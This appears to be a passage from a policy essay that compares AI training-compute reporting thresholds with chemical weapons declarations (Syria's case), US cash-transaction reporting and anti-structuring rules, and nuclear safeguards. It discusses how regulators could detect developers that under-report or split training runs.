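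A few especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds. Because the threshold for declaration is lower than the threshold for inspection, the OPCW knows about sites that are too small to inspect routinely. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a one-page notice at 10²⁵ operations and examine training records only above 10²⁶. It would then know which companies were just below the higher threshold.

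The chemical schedules are harder to copy. A laboratory can identify sarin from a sample, whatever its owner says it is for. The number of operations in a training run doesn't show whether the model forecasts the weather or attacks computer networks, and the same chips can train both. Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences came closest to a schedule, but a regulator would have to inspect the training data to confirm which threshold applied.

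#### Syria's declaration

The industrial thresholds don't apply to chemical weapons, which a country must declare in any amount. Syria's case is therefore evidence about incomplete declarations, not about where to set a threshold.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals by January 2016 and of all 27 declared production facilities by July 2018. These figures cover only what Syria declared, so they can't show whether the process was a complete success.

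The inspectors' questions led Syria to amend its chemical weapons declaration 17 times. The amendments added a production facility, research on five more warfare agents and several thousand munitions. In 2023 the OPCW still couldn't establish what had happened to several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients, and 20 of the 24 issues it had raised were still open. Syria often said that the original documents didn't exist or couldn't be obtained, and from 2021 it refused a visa to the inspectors' lead technical expert.

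An attack can also be evidence that a declaration was incomplete. Investigators found that Syrian government forces had used sarin in 2017, after the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention concluded that Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. A cyberattack with an unknown AI model would be weaker evidence of an unreported training run, because the attackers might have used a stolen model or one trained with too little computing to require a report.

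After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors visit places they had not been able to enter before. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that Syria had declared 26 locations, but that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria also reported 75 previously undeclared cylinders at a site in the Aleppo area, but they later disappeared.

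In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The search has continued, and in November Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, reported that a team had identified more equipment probably linked to making or using chemical weapons. Syria's own ambassador to the organisation, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

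The missing documents are the most useful warning for AI, because a regulator might be unable to reconstruct a training run once the company has deleted its logs, even if new managers wanted to help. A reporting law should therefore require companies to keep training logs for years.

The OPCW's members also changed how they rewarded corrections. In 2021 they had suspended Syria's voting rights until it completed a list of measures, including resolving every open issue. In November 2025 they let the executive council take partial progress into account, and in July 2026 the council restored Syria's vote, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). An AI regulator could likewise reduce the penalty for a developer that corrects an old report before anyone finds the mistake, since the developer would otherwise have a good reason to keep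 quiet.

### Large cash transactions

In the United States, banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Because a bank reports on its customer, the closest AI equivalent is a cloud company reporting on a customer that rents a large amount of computing power, rather than a developer reporting on itself.

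#### Splitting a transaction

A customer with $18,000 could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. Since 1987 banks have had to add up a day's transactions when they know the same person made or benefits from them, even at different branches. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is also a federal crime, even if the money is legal. In the 1990s the government also required banks to report suspicious activity, including such splitting.

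In each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, banks reported more than 900,000 suspected cases of customers splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many police and federal agents told GAO that the threshold helps because criminals attract attention in other ways when they try to avoid it. That benefit depends on banks also reporting suspicious activity, since the threshold alone would miss two $9,000 deposits made on different days.

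Lawmakers could apply both rules to AI by counting related training stages together and banning developers from splitting a run to avoid a report. The ban would be harder to enforce than it is for cash, because developers often have good engineering reasons to train in stages or at several sites. A regulator would therefore need evidence of intent, such as internal messages. Counting stages together doesn't require proof of intent, but someone has to be able to see all the parts of a run. A bank can add up deposits at its own branches but can't see deposits at other banks, and a cloud company similarly can't see what its customers rent from other providers.

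The rule for adding transactions together has confused even experienced filers. One large bank told GAO that it collected details of anyone making a transaction of $500 or more, while three others did so only for transactions above $10,000.

#### Millions of unread reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from fiscal year 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. That figure leaves out agencies' use of their own copies of the database, and officers can read some details in the search results without opening a report. But it counts reports that somebody downloaded in bulk and may never have read. The figure is therefore not the share of reports that law enforcement looks at, though Warren Davidson, who chairs a House subcommittee, described it that way in July 2026, according to the House Financial Services Committee's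 *National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions Subcommittee Reviews Financial Crimes*.

In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of the agencies with direct access to cash reports considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, but 64% could have used suspicious-activity reports instead with similar efficiency. The tax agency's criminal investigators opened only about 35 cases a year from cash reports. Agencies mostly search the reports for people they are already investigating.

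This experience is an argument against collecting routine reports at a very low threshold, such as 10²³ operations, unless the regulator knows what it will search them for. It applies much less to a threshold of 10²⁶, which would produce few enough reports for officials to read them all.

#### A threshold from 1972

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and GAO calculates that a threshold that high would have cut reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut banks' reports by 65% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited in an earlier GAO review.

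Congress told the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the department still hadn't published its findings in July 2024. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A duty to review a threshold, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, doesn't guarantee a timely review.

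The Treasury has been quicker to lower the threshold where it sees a particular risk. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires money-services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Such orders last up to 180 days, though FinCEN can renew them. An AI regulator could use a similar power to lower its threshold temporarily. After a series of cyberattacks, for instance, it could lower the threshold for models trained on hacking data.

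Inflation can only make the cash-reporting threshold too low, but a compute threshold may need to rise or fall, so no simple index could keep the compute threshold up to date.

#### Routine examinations

Bank examiners check whether the reports banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) are on time and accurate. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* reports that examiners cited about 23% of banks each year from 2015 to 2018 for violating the act. Most violations were technical, and late reports of cash transactions were among the most common. If banks with decades of practice make so many mistakes, AI developers probably make some too.

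### How well the comparisons fit AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed case for borrowing from the nuclear system. It proposes an international agency that would monitor how countries regulate the largest training runs. Countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips. A registry would give each chip a unique number, and auditors would check its location at random.

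Belfield's best argument is that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each nuclear-related item under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments could therefore record new chips at a few factories. But that wouldn't locate the millions of chips already sold or show what anyone was doing with them. Threatening to withhold chips would also have little effect on a country that could make good ones itself.

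| | Nuclear material | Scheduled chemicals | Cash | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors examine afterwards? | The material and traces of it | Chemicals, munitions and residues | Bank records | Logs, chips and the model |
| Does the declared item itself indicate danger? | Largely | Yes for warfare agents, less for industrial chemicals | No | No |
| Does a fixed threshold keep its meaning? | Largely | Largely | No | No |

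The last row gives the most serious objection to the nuclear comparison. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger. An agency could therefore verify every declaration and still miss dangerous models. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across distant sites.

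The governments of Iraq and Syria controlled their own territory and could keep inspectors out, so their programmes were harder to expose than a company's unreported training run should be. The comparison with Iraq fits better if a government is helping the company hide the run.

Past cases can suggest which failures to look for and which fixes to try, but they can't show how often AI developers will file false reports or what share an inspector would catch. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which testers try to defeat the checks. For example, a cooperating developer could hide a training run of known size among its ordinary work to test whether the regulator's inspectors find it.
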